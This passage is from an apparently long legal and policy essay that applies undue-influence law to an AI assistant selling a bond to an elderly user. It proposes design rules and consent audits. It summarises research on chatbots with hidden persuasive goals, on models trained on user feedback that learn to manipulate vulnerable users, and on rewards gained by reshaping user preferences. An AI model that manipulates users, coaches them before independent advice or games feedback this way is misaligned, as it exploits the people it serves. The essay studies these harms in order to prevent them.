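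Ruth's adviser could easily end up in the same position. If the assistant prepares the papers, it may correctly state the interest rate, the term and the issuer's credit rating but leave out that £60,000 is two-thirds of Ruth's savings.

In the High Court of Australia's *Thorne v Kennedy* (2017), the adviser had the facts and gave excellent advice, but it didn't help. Ms Thorne, a 36-year-old with almost no money, met Mr Kennedy, a 67-year-old property developer worth at least 18 million Australian dollars, on a website for potential brides (both names are pseudonyms). She moved to Australia to marry him, and he told her that the wedding was off unless she signed an agreement. Ten days before the wedding, when her family had flown in and her dress was ready, he drove her to an independent specialist in family law and waited outside in the car. She first learned what was in the agreement at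 that meeting.

The agreement gave Ms Thorne nothing if she and Mr Kennedy separated within three years, and a single payment of $50,000 if they separated later without children. Her solicitor called this sum "piteously small" and told her not to sign. Ms Thorne understood her to say that it was the worst agreement the solicitor had ever seen. Ms Thorne signed it four days before the wedding, and signed a nearly identical one that November, again against advice. Mr Kennedy telephoned during the meeting about the second agreement to ask how much longer she would be.

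The couple separated in 2011, and the court set both agreements aside. The trial judge had found that without the relationship Ms Thorne would have "No job, no visa, no home, no place, no community", and that she believed she had no choice. Five of the seven High Court judges found undue influence, and all seven found that Mr Kennedy had unconscionably exploited her position. The five thought that signing an agreement she knew to be grossly unreasonable could itself be a sign of undue influence, so the advice she had received supported her case.

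Maher and Puttick notice a perverse incentive. The more strongly a solicitor advises against a deal, the better the client's chance of escaping it later, so someone might sign a bad agreement as a bet. It would be a poor bet, since Ms Thorne signed in 2007 and did not win until 2017. Other lawyers worry that the decision treats adults as incapable of choosing even after advice. But Ms Thorne's solicitor did not stop her from signing. The decision only prevented Mr Kennedy, who knew about her dependence and had partly caused it, from keeping what she signed away. He could have reduced that risk by offering terms that a good solicitor might have recommended.

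All this affects how much a meeting with an adviser proves. In the earlier illustrative calculation, a suspicious transaction like Ruth's had a 51% chance of involving misused influence. Going ahead after advice changes that figure only if victims of such misuse are more or less likely than other people to go ahead. The percentages below are also illustrative.

| The advice | Goes ahead if there was no misuse | Goes ahead if there was misuse | New chance of misuse |
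|---|---|---|---|
| Adviser has all the facts and considers only her interests | 80% | 20% | 21% |
| Adviser sees only what the assistant prepared | 80% | 80% | 51% |
| Adviser strongly opposes the deal | 10% | 60% | 86% |

After real advice, clients are four times as likely to go ahead if there was no misuse as if there was, so a client's decision to go ahead cuts the chance of misuse to about 21%. If the adviser sees only what the assistant chose to include, clients go ahead equally often with or without misuse, and the meeting is no evidence against misuse. The last row represents a case like Ms Thorne's. A court therefore needs to know what the adviser saw and recommended, because a certificate that records only that a meeting took place could fit any of the three rows.

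### California's certificate

In 1993, newspapers and others reported that a California lawyer had been drafting estate plans for elderly clients that included large gifts to himself and his colleagues. The state responded with a presumption that gifts to drafters and carers result from fraud or undue influence, according to the California Law Revision Commission's *Donative Transfer Restrictions* (2008). Under California's *Probate Code section 21384*, the presumption does not apply if an independent lawyer reviews the gift. The lawyer must talk to the giver with no heir or beneficiary present, explain how the gift will affect the heirs and anyone who stood to benefit from an earlier document, and try to find out whether fraud or undue influence produced it. The lawyer must then sign a statement that the gift is "not the product of fraud or undue influence".

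This is much closer to *Powell* than to *Coomber*, and it is the kind of confirmation that Lord Nicholls thought banks should not have to seek. Both positions are reasonable, because gifts to the person who drafted the will or to a paid carer are far rarer than family guarantees, and more suspicious. California's *Probate Code section 21370* also defines independence strictly, since the lawyer can have no legal, business, financial, professional or personal relationship with the beneficiary.

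A lawyer who certifies that a gift was made freely may have to defend that opinion later. In *The caregiver statute*, Burstein, an estate planning lawyer in Los Angeles, reports that many independent lawyers don't want to sign because they fear unpaid days giving evidence. In *Better late than never but never late is better*, Phipps (2023) adds that it is not uncommon for lawyers to finish the certificate after the giver has signed the gift. Advice given that late can hardly have freed the decision, although it might reveal that something had gone wrong.

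### What happens in practice

Barristers for the wives in *Etridge* told the House of Lords that independent advice was a fiction and the system "a charade". Sim (2001), in *Risks in advising spouses*, attributes the line to Lord Nicholls, but he was summarising the wives' case, and in three of the appeals no court had yet tested the wives' evidence. Lord Nicholls did call the quality of the advice the most disturbing feature of some of the appeals.

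Auchmuty describes the cases of Mrs Etridge and Mrs Coleman, who both lost. Mrs Etridge's solicitor took her signature without explaining anything and told the bank he had explained everything. The bank paid out before his certificate arrived. In Mrs Coleman's case, a solicitor's clerk asked her husband whether he had explained the documents to her, then asked her to sign. Mrs Etridge also sued the solicitors, who admitted their failure, but a judge awarded her £2 because he thought she would have signed regardless of their advice.

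The judge found that the woman would have signed regardless of what a solicitor told her. Auchmuty objects that nobody can know this, since the woman never had the chance to choose. But if the judge was right, neither a solicitor's certificate nor her signature after advice could have shown that she was free.

Researchers who studied guarantors found much the same pattern outside the courts. Maher and Puttick summarise Belinda Fehlberg's work in England, where advice was usually a basic explanation of the key terms and was often not independent. Many wives who got adequate advice signed anyway for emotional reasons, such as wanting to save the marriage. Jenni Millbank and Jenny Lovric reported in 2004 that most wives in their Australian study had received no independent advice and nobody had suggested it. Even wives whose solicitors strongly advised against signing tended to sign.

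This evidence is discouraging, but it probably makes advice look worse than it is. Studies of people who gave guarantees miss anyone a solicitor talked out of giving one. Fehlberg's research also predates the steps that Lord Nicholls laid down, which at least made it harder for a solicitor to treat the meeting as a formality. The Law Society's conveyancing and land law committee said that treating it as one had already caused many negligence claims, and expected proper advice to take several chargeable hours.

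When the person with the influence relies on a solicitor's involvement, English judges have been willing to question whether it was enough. The Estates Gazette's *Pesticcio v Huet and others* reports a ruling that a solicitor's participation does not guarantee that the giver decided freely, and that the advice must have been relevant and effective enough to free the giver from the influence. Shoosmiths' *Lessons to be learned concerning presumed undue influence* describes a later case in which a man transferred his and his partner's only home at the recipient's suggestion. The judge set the transfer aside even though a solicitor had advised the man on the consequences. In Australia, Carter Newell's *Independence and unconscionability* (2015) reports that a court set aside an elderly woman's guarantee to a lender because nobody competent and disinterested had adequately explained it to her.

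Instead of paying for an adviser, the deployer could disclose to Ruth that it earns money if she buys, which would be cheaper. The nearest experimental evidence is the bookshop study by Salvi and colleagues, where a warning and "Sponsored" labels made no reliable difference to what people chose. People risked very little in that study, and Ruth might take a disclosed commission on £60,000 more seriously. But if she trusts the assistant, she may still conclude that it would recommend the bond without the commission, and nobody in the conversation has a reason to tell her otherwise.

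### A human, a rival system or a second copy

A human adviser is the safest choice for Ruth, if she chooses the adviser herself. She probably needs a financial adviser more than a solicitor, since nobody doubts what the contract means. At £250 an hour, four hours would cost £1,000, which is less than 2% of the price of her bond but half the price of a £2,000 one. So human advice makes sense for life savings but not for ordinary purchases. The adviser would need to see her bank statements, the rival products and the conversations about the bond. Reading two years of conversations would cost far more than £1,000, and an adviser who asked an AI system to summarise them would depend on that system's judgment of what mattered.

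Cole Schotz's *The Risks of Using Artificial Intelligence to Draft Wills and Testamentary Devices* argues that language models can't detect undue influence. They can't see who else is in the room, who is typing, or how the client behaves, and they leave no human witness who can later describe the client's state of mind. The law firm has a commercial interest in this argument, but it is right about cases where someone is physically present, such as a nephew standing behind the client's chair. Ruth's case is different because the suspected influence happened in writing. A solicitor who meets her for an hour sees a lucid woman who likes her assistant. A system that reads the transcripts might detect that the assistant raised the bond on eleven evenings but mentioned the lock-in on only one.

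A rival company's system could do that reading cheaply, and the rival has no reason to protect the deployer. But it might want to sell Ruth something else, so its advice would be independent of the deployer but not disinterested. The two systems could also underestimate the same risk, because developers train their models on much the same public text. Suppose each system approves an unsuitable bond 20% of the time. If their mistakes are unrelated, both approve it only 4% of the time. If they always make the same mistakes, both approve it 20% of the time and the second opinion is worthless. Agreement between two systems is therefore good evidence only if someone has measured how often they make the same mistakes.

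Another copy of the same model makes this problem worse, although it has some use. A copy with no memory of Ruth and no instruction to sell bonds might immediately respond that £60,000 is too much for one product. That would reveal a slant caused by the deployer's instructions or the long relationship. It would not reveal a slant learned in training, such as a tendency to push people towards completed transactions, because every copy would share it. The copy would fail Mr Justice Farwell's test because it would be independent in name only, especially if the deployer runs it and writes its instructions.

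The House of Lords let a husband and wife share a solicitor because the solicitor owes the wife separate professional duties and she can sue if the advice is bad. Neither a copy of the assistant nor a rival system holds a professional licence that it could lose. A company could accept those duties on its system's behalf, but until one does, an AI adviser is better suited to helping a human adviser prepare than to replacing one. It could read the transcripts, list what the assistant left out and suggest questions, while a person meets Ruth and takes responsibility for the advice.

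### Before and after the meeting

Mr Kennedy's car and telephone call show how someone can influence a meeting without being in the room. Ruth's assistant could do the same without any threat. It might mention the day before that advisers tend to be overcautious with older clients, help her choose which papers to bring, and ask her in the evening how it went. If the adviser recommended against the bond, the assistant could answer each point at greater length than the adviser had time for. Ms Thorne's judges listed time to reflect on advice among the things that matter, but that time helps only if Ruth spends it away from the assistant's influence. If she spent a week thinking it over with the assistant, she could end up less free than when she left the adviser's office.

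An adviser can sometimes deal with the dependence itself. Maher and Puttick say that advice rarely helps against duress because it cannot expand a person's options. Ms Thorne's solicitor, for example, couldn't give her a visa or a home. Ruth's position is easier. If she is afraid the assistant will stop paying her bills, an adviser can help her set up direct debits in an afternoon.

Attachment is harder to remove, and one conversation is unlikely to undo two years of daily ones. It may not have to, because people make many sound decisions out of affection. The widow in *Coomber* acted out of devotion to her dead husband's wishes, and her decision stood. The adviser therefore needs to find out whether Ruth can judge this purchase separately from her fondness for the assistant. The adviser could show her a similar bond from an unconnected company that pays slightly more. If she compares the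 two and takes the better one, or has a sensible reason to prefer the first, she is probably deciding for herself. If she says she would feel disloyal buying anywhere else, the advice has not freed her, even though she understood it.

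## Turning the doctrine into design requirements

A court looks at Ruth's purchase after the affiliate has her money. The deployer could build similar protection into the assistant beforehand, and would then have evidence to offer if anyone sued. It could turn each element of the doctrine into a rule for the software to follow.

| Legal element | Trigger | What the system does | Cost | How it fails |
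|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transaction that calls for explanation | Any purchase, gift or disclosure | Checks its size, whether the user can undo it, and what the deployer gains | The deployer must know roughly what the user owns | The seller splits one large sale into small ones |
| Trust used for gain | The deployer earns from the user's choice | Leaves the sale to a separate, labelled system | Lost sales and some inconvenience | The adviser still learns which advice sells |
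| A decision free of the influence | A purchase that fails the first check | Gets a second yes through a channel the assistant can't reach | A bank or other outsider must take part | The assistant coaches the user beforehand |
| Time to reflect | The same | Drops the subject for a week | A good offer may expire | The assistant prepares the user before the week starts |
| Motives of the person's own | A conflict with a recorded wish | Shows the user the earlier wish and slows the purchase | Users must keep their wishes up to date | The assistant helped to write them |
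| Burden of proof | Any recommendation on a large purchase | Keeps the conversation, the options and the commissions | Privacy | The log has the words but not the reasons for them |

### Sorting transactions

Lord Nicholls protected Christmas presents from legal challenge by asking whether ordinary motives explain a transaction. Software is bad at judging motives, but it can apply cruder tests. A designer could require the full checks when a purchase takes more than 5% of a person's savings and either she can't get the money back within a month or the deployer earns from the sale. Ruth's threshold would then be £4,500, which is well above what she spends on tea, while the bond is about thirteen times that amount.

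Someone with £400 in the bank would face the full checks over a £25 train ticket, so the rule should exempt purchases below perhaps £500. The system should also add up a year's purchases from the same group of companies; otherwise the affiliate could avoid the checks by selling Ruth thirty £2,000 bonds. Cosmetic surgery and the release of medical records need a separate trigger, because their price is a poor measure of what is at stake. That trigger could be any permanent step that the assistant suggested.

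A fixed threshold encourages companies to make sales just below it. A sliding scale would avoid that, but users and engineers would find it harder to predict. Lady Simler preferred a yes-or-no test for lenders that handle many applications, and a company with millions of users has the same reason to want one.

### Keeping the adviser away from the sale

Mr Justice Farwell would not accept a solicitor who acted for both sides. Under the same rule, the AI system that advises Ruth would have no sales target and no information about commissions. A separate system would do the selling, tell her that it is a seller, and have no access to her two years of conversation.

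*The Limits of Artificial Companionship* (Figueroa, 2026) argues that the law should prohibit undisclosed promotion in conversations with companion apps. People talk to a companion for comfort or company and interpret its replies accordingly. If it recommends a beauty product to someone who feels ugly, in the same caring tone as its other replies, she has no cue to treat the recommendation as an advertisement, and the harm remains even if every claim about the product is true. One example comes from the researcher Claire Boine, who tested the companion app Replika. Although she had set it to friendship mode, after sixteen messages it offered her a selfie, showed a blurred, suggestive picture, and invited her to pay for a subscription to see it clearly.

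The law already makes similar distinctions. An American statute targets outside sellers who approach online shoppers just after checkout, when the shoppers think they have finished buying. EU law treats hidden commercial intent as misleading if it is likely to change what a consumer decides. Figueroa accepts that companion apps have not yet fully adopted conversational advertising, and that the loss from a single prompt may look trivial. The case for acting early is that business models are hard to change once companies depend on them.

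Figueroa's main proposal concerns *undisclosed* promotion, but the suggested amendment to the statutes would keep all advertising out of the dialogue. The stricter version is easier to defend, since labels did not reliably help in the bookshop experiment. Either version is hard to apply to an assistant like Ruth's, which asks about her knee and pays the gas bill in the same conversation. The rule for such a system could depend on who profits, so that the assistant could discuss money freely but never recommend anything that pays its deployer.

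### A second yes and a week of silence

Asking Ruth to confirm is useful only if she could change her answer. The assistant therefore can't deliver the question, and it shouldn't be able to read it, draft her reply or discuss it with her. That is difficult when the assistant already handles her email and bank account. The confirmation would have to come by post, by telephone or through a bank login the assistant doesn't have.

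Banks already send codes to confirm payments, but these mainly verify who is paying. A useful message would tell Ruth what share of her savings she is committing, for how long, and what the deployer earns. It would let her accept, decline, or choose a smaller amount, and the sale would lapse if she didn't answer.

The waiting period gives Ruth time to think without the assistant's help. In 2023 Britain's Financial Conduct Authority introduced a 24-hour wait for people making a first high-risk investment with a firm, but a day is short for someone who talks to the seller's system every morning. During a longer wait, the assistant could not bring up the bond. If Ruth did, it would give her a fixed sheet of facts and the name of an outside adviser. It would also have to avoid related subjects, because a week of remarks about inflation could persuade her to buy the bond even if the assistant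 never mentioned it.

Nobody knows how long the wait should be. Hackenburg and colleagues followed up with participants only after several months, so their results don't show how much of the effect fades in a week. An attachment built over two years will certainly outlast a week's wait. If an offer might expire during the wait, the deployer can hold the price, at least when its own affiliate is the seller.

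A refusal needs protection as well. If Ruth says no, the assistant should not bring up the bond again for months, because a system that may ask every evening needs her to agree only once.

### Wishes recorded earlier

It can help a defendant if the giver had their own long-standing reasons, and a system can look for such reasons if the user has written them down. When Ruth first lets the assistant handle her money, she might record with her bank that she wants to keep £25,000 easily accessible and lock nothing away for more than three years.

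People's wishes can change for good reasons as they learn, as when Pettigrew's Holt came to want a second child, so a purchase that conflicts with these wishes isn't necessarily a mistake. When there is a conflict, Ruth should be shown her old wish, and the purchase should be delayed but not blocked. Agreement with the record is also weak evidence if the assistant suggested what to write. The record is most useful if she made it before she came to depend on the assistant and can change it only through the bank.

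Logs support all these rules, and they should include any alternative wordings that the deployer tested on other customers.

### Exposing the tactic as it happens

A deployer might prefer warnings to delays. Smith, Eslami and colleagues (2026), in *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster*, tested a much more specific warning than the bookshop's labels. They had 488 Americans seek advice from a chatbot with a hidden harmful aim, such as nudging people towards high-risk decisions when they asked about managing money. Everyone talked to the same chatbot, but 238 used an interface called DISARM.

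After the chatbot's third reply, DISARM showed a notice that the chatbot could be manipulative. It tagged each manipulative reply as emotional, cognitive or social pressure. A user who clicked on a reply saw the relevant phrase highlighted, the name of the tactic, an explanation of how it might affect her, and the hidden aim it might serve. A summary modelled on a nutrition label kept count across the conversation.

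Without DISARM, people's beliefs moved 15.3 points out of 100 towards the chatbot's aim. With it they moved 3.3 points, 78% less. People with DISARM also trusted the chatbot much less and were less inclined to follow its advice, though the second effect was smaller. About 40% of their messages contained no resistance, and fewer than 5% challenged the chatbot's motives.

This is encouraging, but the interface had an advantage that few real ones would have. The chatbot chose its tactic in a written plan before each reply, and DISARM read the plan. When Smith and colleagues tried to identify tactics from the conversation alone, two of the researchers agreed only moderately about which tactics were present, and an AI classifier agreed with them little better than chance. A deployer can read its own assistant's plans, but a tactic won't be identified there if the assistant picked it up in training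 without representing it as a tactic.

The experiment also had no honest chatbot, so it can't show whether DISARM helps people tell good advice from bad or makes them reject both. This matters for consent because a warning that reduces acceptance of good and bad advice by the same proportion doesn't change the likelihood ratio. Smith and colleagues also worry that a visible safeguard may reassure people into staying with a system they should leave. They suggest using the chatbot's plan to block manipulative replies before they reach the user, and having the system change its behaviour when users refuse or complain.

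### Training that gives no credit for changing what people want

Stopping bad replies one at a time is harder if training keeps producing them. Suppose developers reward an assistant for how satisfied Ruth is with her choice. Given what she wants now, she would rate a savings account 7 out of 10 and the bond 4. After three weeks of persuasion, she would rate the bond 9. The assistant therefore gets the most reward by changing what Ruth wants and then satisfying her new wishes.

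Sebastian Farquhar, Ryan Carey and Tom Everitt proposed a remedy in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* (2022). Developers draw a causal diagram of how the system's actions lead to reward, and mark some parts of the world as "delicate". They then reward only the effects that don't pass through those parts. If Ruth's wishes are delicate, the two objectives are:

Ordinary score = the outcome, rated by the wishes she has after the system's influence

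Path-specific score = the outcome, rated by the wishes she would have had without it

The bond now scores 4 however well the assistant sells it, so the savings account scores higher. The method removes the incentive to change Ruth's wishes, but the assistant may still change them by accident. Developers also have to estimate what she would have wanted, which nobody can observe. Her recorded wishes would be a reasonable place to start.

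Later work makes the problem look harder. In *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) compared eight ways to define a good objective when a system can alter what people want. Each either allowed influence that people would object to or made the system too cautious. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained language models on feedback from simulated users. Even when only 2% of the users were open to manipulation, the models could learn to identify and manipulate them while treating everyone else properly. Manipulating so few users would hardly change an average satisfaction score.

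A 2025 method called MONA, by Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, limits how far ahead training can reward a system. It rewards each step for its immediate result and for an overseer's judgment of whether it is a good step, but not for what the step makes possible later. An assistant trained this way would earn no reward for building Ruth's trust in March to sell her a bond in May, unless the overseer approved of that step. The researchers tested MONA on tasks such as writing code and reviewing loan applications, so its effect on long relationships with people can only be inferred so far. MONA also does not stop a deployer from comparing two finished versions of the assistant and keeping the one with higher sales.

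### Ruth's purchase under these rules

On a Monday evening Ruth complains that her savings earn very little. The assistant is not allowed to recommend the affiliate's bond, so it explains the kinds of product available and offers a comparison of the whole market. Ruth notices the bond in the list and asks to buy £60,000 of it. A separate system introduces itself as the seller and takes over.

The order exceeds her threshold, she can't get the money back for ten years, and the deployer earns a commission. The order also conflicts with her wish not to lock any money away for more than three years, although it leaves her £30,000, which is more than the £25,000 she wants to keep within reach. The seller's system tells her that the order will wait a week and that she can see an independent adviser in the meantime. When she asks the assistant on Wednesday what it really thinks, it gives her the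 fact sheet and the adviser's number.

The next Monday her bank calls. It tells her that the bond would tie up two-thirds of her savings for ten years and that the deployer would earn £1,800. It also reads her what she wrote about three years. She can buy the bond, buy less of it, or do nothing.

The benefit of these checks depends on whom they stop. In the earlier example, a persuasive system sold the bond to 95 people in 100, only 19 of whom it suited. Suppose the checks lead 10% of those 19 and 70% of the other 76 to withdraw (these rates are invented). About 17 suitable buyers and 23 unsuitable ones remain. The likelihood ratio rises from 1 to 3, and the share of buyers whom the bond suits rises from 20% to 43%. About 53 people avoid a bad purchase and two miss a good one. If the checks put off both groups equally, they would reduce sales without making each remaining yes more informative.

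### What existing rules require

No law that now applies to AI systems requires this sequence. The EU's AI Act comes closest to addressing manipulation directly. Since February 2025, Article 5 has banned AI systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques, but only if the technique aims to distort a person's behaviour, or does distort it, by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision. The technique must also lead to a decision the person would not otherwise have made, and significant harm must result or be reasonably likely. A second ban covers exploiting vulnerabilities due to age, disability or a person's social or economic situation. Under the European Commission's non-binding 2025 guidelines, the harm can be financial, and lawful persuasion is not banned.

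Someone in Ruth's position in the EU would struggle to meet the requirement about informed decisions, because she read and understood the terms. She would also have to show significant harm, which is difficult if the bond is sound. Undue influence requires proof of neither. *Manipulation and the AI Act* accepts that the Act covers harm that builds up over time, but doubts that it will stop a chatbot that manipulates someone through many seemingly insignificant conversations. Figueroa objects that Article 5 rests on malicious intent, and prefers consumer law. That objection is a little too strong, since a distorting effect can be enough without an intent to distort, but companies could still dispute whether their techniques were "purposefully" manipulative.

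Consumer law may soon reach further. The European Commission's *Digital Fairness Act* (2026), proposed on 11 November, would replace the EU's directive on unfair commercial practices with a regulation that applies directly in every member state. The European Parliament and the Council have yet to take positions on it. According to the EU Internet Law & Policy Blog's *The Digital Fairness Act* (2026), Article 10 would forbid traders to design or run online interfaces in ways likely to "deceive or manipulate consumers". The Commission could fine companies up to 6% of worldwide turnover in some cross-border cases. The rules would apply a year after the act enters into force.

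The proposed EU Digital Fairness Act would blacklist ten practices, including repeated attempts to make people reverse a decision, so the design rule that a no should end the matter might become law. Much else is uncertain for assistants, including whether an interface includes what a chatbot says or only the screen around it, which judges would have to decide. The EU Internet Law & Policy Blog also notes that the Commission's preferred option had included a general ban on personalised advertising that exploits vulnerabilities, but the proposal's article on such advertising leaves it out. In *Assessing the EU Digital Fairness Act and Its Promise of Consumer Protection*, their first assessment of the proposal, Sibony, Esposito and colleagues (2026) left open whether the proposal protects consumers well where AI agents are involved.

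American legislators have concentrated on suicide, self-harm and children. *AI Chatbots* (2026), a survey of the new state laws by Virginia's legislative commission on technology (JCOTS), counted 16 chatbot bills signed that year by the end of July. Several states modelled their proposals on California's SB 243 of 2025, which requires operators of companion chatbots to have a protocol against suicidal content. For minors, it also requires a disclosure that the chatbot isn't human and a reminder every three hours to take a break. Figueroa points out that the Californian law doesn't cover conversational advertising. Newer proposals do limit manipulative design, but mainly for minors, and many exempt customer service chatbots. JCOTS recommends defining chatbots by their features instead, since people seek companionship from general-purpose systems too. That definition would cover Ruth's assistant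 whatever its deployer called it.

Some developers have written stricter rules for themselves. Anthropic's January 2026 constitution for Claude tells the model to influence people only by legitimate means, such as evidence and sound argument, and never by exploiting psychological weaknesses. It treats influence that Claude wouldn't be comfortable disclosing as a warning sign. The February 2025 version of OpenAI's Model Spec forbids the assistant to steer users to pursue its own agenda, including by selective emphasis. These rules address the conduct that worried Ruth's lawyers more directly than the statutes do. But they are instructions to a model, which may not follow them reliably, and Ruth has no obvious way to enforce them against a deployer. The engineering body IEEE published a voluntary standard on emulated empathy in 2024 and began work on a recommended practice for partner-like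 AI systems. The recommended practice is closer to her case but wouldn't bind anyone by itself.

### Fatigue, paternalism and lost benefits

People stop reading warnings they see too often. Domínguez de Olazábal (2026), in *The EU Promises Digital Fairness*, fears that the proposed act will repeat the history of cookie banners, because it deals with addictive features largely by letting users turn them off. Companies could make the controls tiresome, and users' irritation would then become an argument for weaker law. The Commission considered turning these features off by default for everyone but rejected the idea, partly to avoid disrupting business models. Among respondents to its consultation who supported action on addictive design, 58% preferred that users opt in.

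Most of the design rules avoid this problem because they restrict the system and ask nothing of the user. Ruth doesn't have to click anything for the assistant to stay silent, keep records or work without a sales target. Only the confirmation needs her attention. If she makes 400 purchases a year and two exceed the threshold, she gets two calls. A deployer could defeat the safeguard by asking her to confirm all 400.

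A competent adult may still resent waiting a week to spend her own money. Lord Justice Bowen answered a similar complaint by saying that the law restrains the recipient. That answer works fairly well here, because Ruth can buy a bond from an unconnected company the same afternoon, provided her bank doesn't apply the checks to everyone. It is weaker for someone who is housebound or nearly blind and buys everything through the assistant, because limiting the assistant also limits her ability to buy. She should be able to shorten the wait or turn it off, as long as she does so through the bank and the change takes a few days to apply. Otherwise the assistant would first try to persuade her to turn it off.

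The remaining objection is that some persuasion does people good. An assistant may talk a smoker into quitting, or persuade Ruth to move money out of an account that pays no interest. The rules for large transactions don't restrict most persuasion of this kind, since quitting smoking costs nothing and earns the deployer nothing. The rules do need an exception for urgent medical care, where a week's silence could be dangerous and the assistant should send the person straight to a doctor.

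The training rules put more at risk, because a system that isn't rewarded for changing what people want may also not be rewarded for helping them want something better. If a user asks for help to enjoy exercise, she has chosen the change, so developers could reward it. But a widower who has stopped wanting to see his friends hasn't asked for any change. An assistant trained to serve his present wishes would keep him company at home every evening, and its deployer would benefit from the increased usage.

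## What an audit of AI-obtained consent would measure

A judge in Ruth's case sees only her purchase and has to infer what she would have done without the assistant, but an auditor can compare thousands of purchases. If the deployer shows the bond to some customers in a plain leaflet and lets the assistant sell it to others, the auditor can count how many more people agree because of the assistant, and check whether the extra buyers had good reason to refuse.

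### Four measures and a worked example

An audit would first measure how far acceptance rises above the neutral baseline set by the leaflet. A rise isn't suspicious in itself, so the audit would also measure the likelihood ratio, which shows how well acceptance tracks suitability.

The third measure is how many buyers change their minds during a waiting period in which the assistant can't discuss the purchase. If many withdraw, the assistant's influence probably didn't last through a week of thought. We learn less if few withdraw, since the bookshop's readers mostly stood by choices the chatbot had steered. The fourth measure is how much the first three differ between vulnerable users and everyone else. Vulnerable users might include people who recently lost a partner or who talk to the assistant for hours a day.

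Suppose an auditor randomly assigns 10,000 customers to the leaflet and 10,000 to the assistant, and the bond suits 2,000 people in each group. These figures, and any below that don't come from a named study, are illustrative.

| | Suited people who accept | Unsuited people who accept | Likelihood ratio | Share of buyers it suits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leaflet | 30% (600) | 5% (400) | 6 | 60% |
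| Assistant | 60% (1,200) | 48% (3,840) | 1.25 | 24% |

The assistant sells five times as many bonds as the leaflet, but the bond doesn't suit 85% of the extra buyers. If the assistant had still persuaded 60% of the customers the bond suits but only 6% of the others, the ratio of those two rates would have been 10, which is better than the leaflet's.

Any one of the 3,840 unsuited buyers may have had her own reasons for buying, as 400 unsuited people did after reading the leaflet. If her purchase was small, a judge would have no cause to ask about it. But random assignment made the two groups alike, so such reasons should be equally common in both and can't explain the difference between 3,840 and 400. If the assistant put off nobody who would have bought after reading the leaflet, about nine in ten of the 3,840 bought because of the assistant.

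This catches losses that the courts would miss. Suppose an unsuitable bond costs each buyer £40. Nobody sues over £40, but the assistant's 3,440 extra unsuited buyers lose £137,600 in total, and at a company with a million customers the losses would be nearly £14 million. The deployer can reply that the assistant also brought the bond to 600 more people who benefited from it. If they gained £250 each, customers as a group would gain more than they lost. That would be a good argument that the assistant does more good than harm, but one customer's gain doesn't make another customer's consent valid.

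### Deciding what suits a person

Someone has to sort the customers into suited and unsuited, and it shouldn't be the deployer, which could decide that its bond suits anyone with savings. A regulator could set criteria, such as when a person will need the money and how large a loss she could bear. Any wishes she had recorded earlier would also help.

These labels will sometimes be wrong, because people have reasons that no questionnaire covers. The audit can tolerate some error, since a label doesn't stop anyone from buying. Suppose one person in ten in each labelled group belongs in the other. The leaflet's ratio then appears to be 3.7 instead of 6, and the assistant's 1.2 instead of 1.25. The difference is still obvious, but the leaflet would fail a fixed pass mark of 4, so the auditor should compare the assistant with the leaflet rather than with a fixed pass mark.

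An auditor could avoid part of the argument by planting offers. For example, the assistant could promote a bond that pays one percentage point less than an otherwise identical bond offered beside it. Hardly anyone has a reason to choose the lower-paying bond, so its sales would measure how often the assistant can sell something plainly worse. The auditor would cancel the orders before any money moved. This test can't show how the assistant handles harder cases, like a sound bond that locks up too much of someone's savings.

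### How many people, and whether to randomise them

Twenty unsuited people in each group would usually be enough to detect a gap as wide as the one between 5% and 48%. For subtler steering, such as a rise from 5% to 7%, an auditor needs about 2,200 unsuited people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting it at the usual standard of statistical significance. If the rise affects only a vulnerable 2% of users, and the auditor samples customers at random, each group needs about 110,000 unsuited people. A large company has that many customers, but a small one may not.

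Randomly assigning people to a persuasive system could lead some of them into bad purchases. In *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026), most of them at Google DeepMind, judged it indefensible to cause real harm in an experiment. They used invented investment funds and small bonuses, and told participants the truth afterwards. This protects participants but prevents such studies from observing anyone risk their life savings.

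If the product is already on sale, the auditor can also randomly give some customers the leaflet instead of the assistant. This trial exposes nobody to more persuasion than they would face anyway, and it can include the vulnerable people whom researchers normally screen out. Leaving the other customers with the assistant is acceptable while nobody knows whether it does harm. Once early results show 48% of unsuited people buying, the auditor should stop the trial and the deployer should offer refunds.

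Customers may still object to being in an experiment they didn't choose. A clause in the terms of service would be a poor way to get their consent, particularly in an audit of consent. The deployer could tell customers plainly that it varies how it presents products and let them opt out. It shouldn't tell them which version they have, since that might change how they respond.

### The tests that exist

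The study by Akbulut and colleagues is the closest existing test to such an audit. They ran nine experiments with 10,101 people in Britain, the United States and India, using Google's Gemini 3 Pro. In the financial experiments, each person divided an imaginary £1,000, or a similar sum in local currency, between a stable fund and a risky one. Participants then either read cards that favoured one fund or discussed the choice with a chatbot that had a hidden goal of promoting one fund. The researchers told one version not to deceive anyone and another to use manipulative tactics such as guilt, fear and false urgency. Afterwards, participants divided the money again and decided whether to stake a small real bonus on their choice.

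| What people saw | Switched to the promoted fund | Staked some of the bonus |
|---|---|---|
| Cards favouring one fund | 35% | 52% |
| Chatbot with a hidden goal | 62% | 60% |
| Chatbot also told to manipulate | 65% | 62% |

The first column covers only people who initially preferred the other fund. The differences between the two chatbots in this table could be due to chance. So a deployer that gives its assistant only a sales goal and forbids it to deceive may get nearly the same results as one that tells its assistant to manipulate.

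Manipulative language in a transcript is not a reliable sign that a chatbot changed someone's views, which is a problem for any audit that searches for such language. The idea behind these searches comes from *A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI* (2024), by El-Sayed, Akbulut and colleagues, which separates the harm in the process of manipulation from the harm in its outcome. In the experiments on public policy, 30.3% of the replies from the chatbot told to manipulate contained a manipulative tactic, compared with 8.8% of the other chatbot's, but the two changed people's views about equally often. People whose chatbot appealed to fear or guilt were less likely to move toward its position. The AI model that searched for these tactics also agreed with human labels only 57% of the time on difficult examples.

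Asking the customers doesn't solve this either. In the financial experiments, people rated the statement that the chatbot's main priority was helping them make the best decision for themselves, and both versions of the chatbot scored about 3.8 out of 5.

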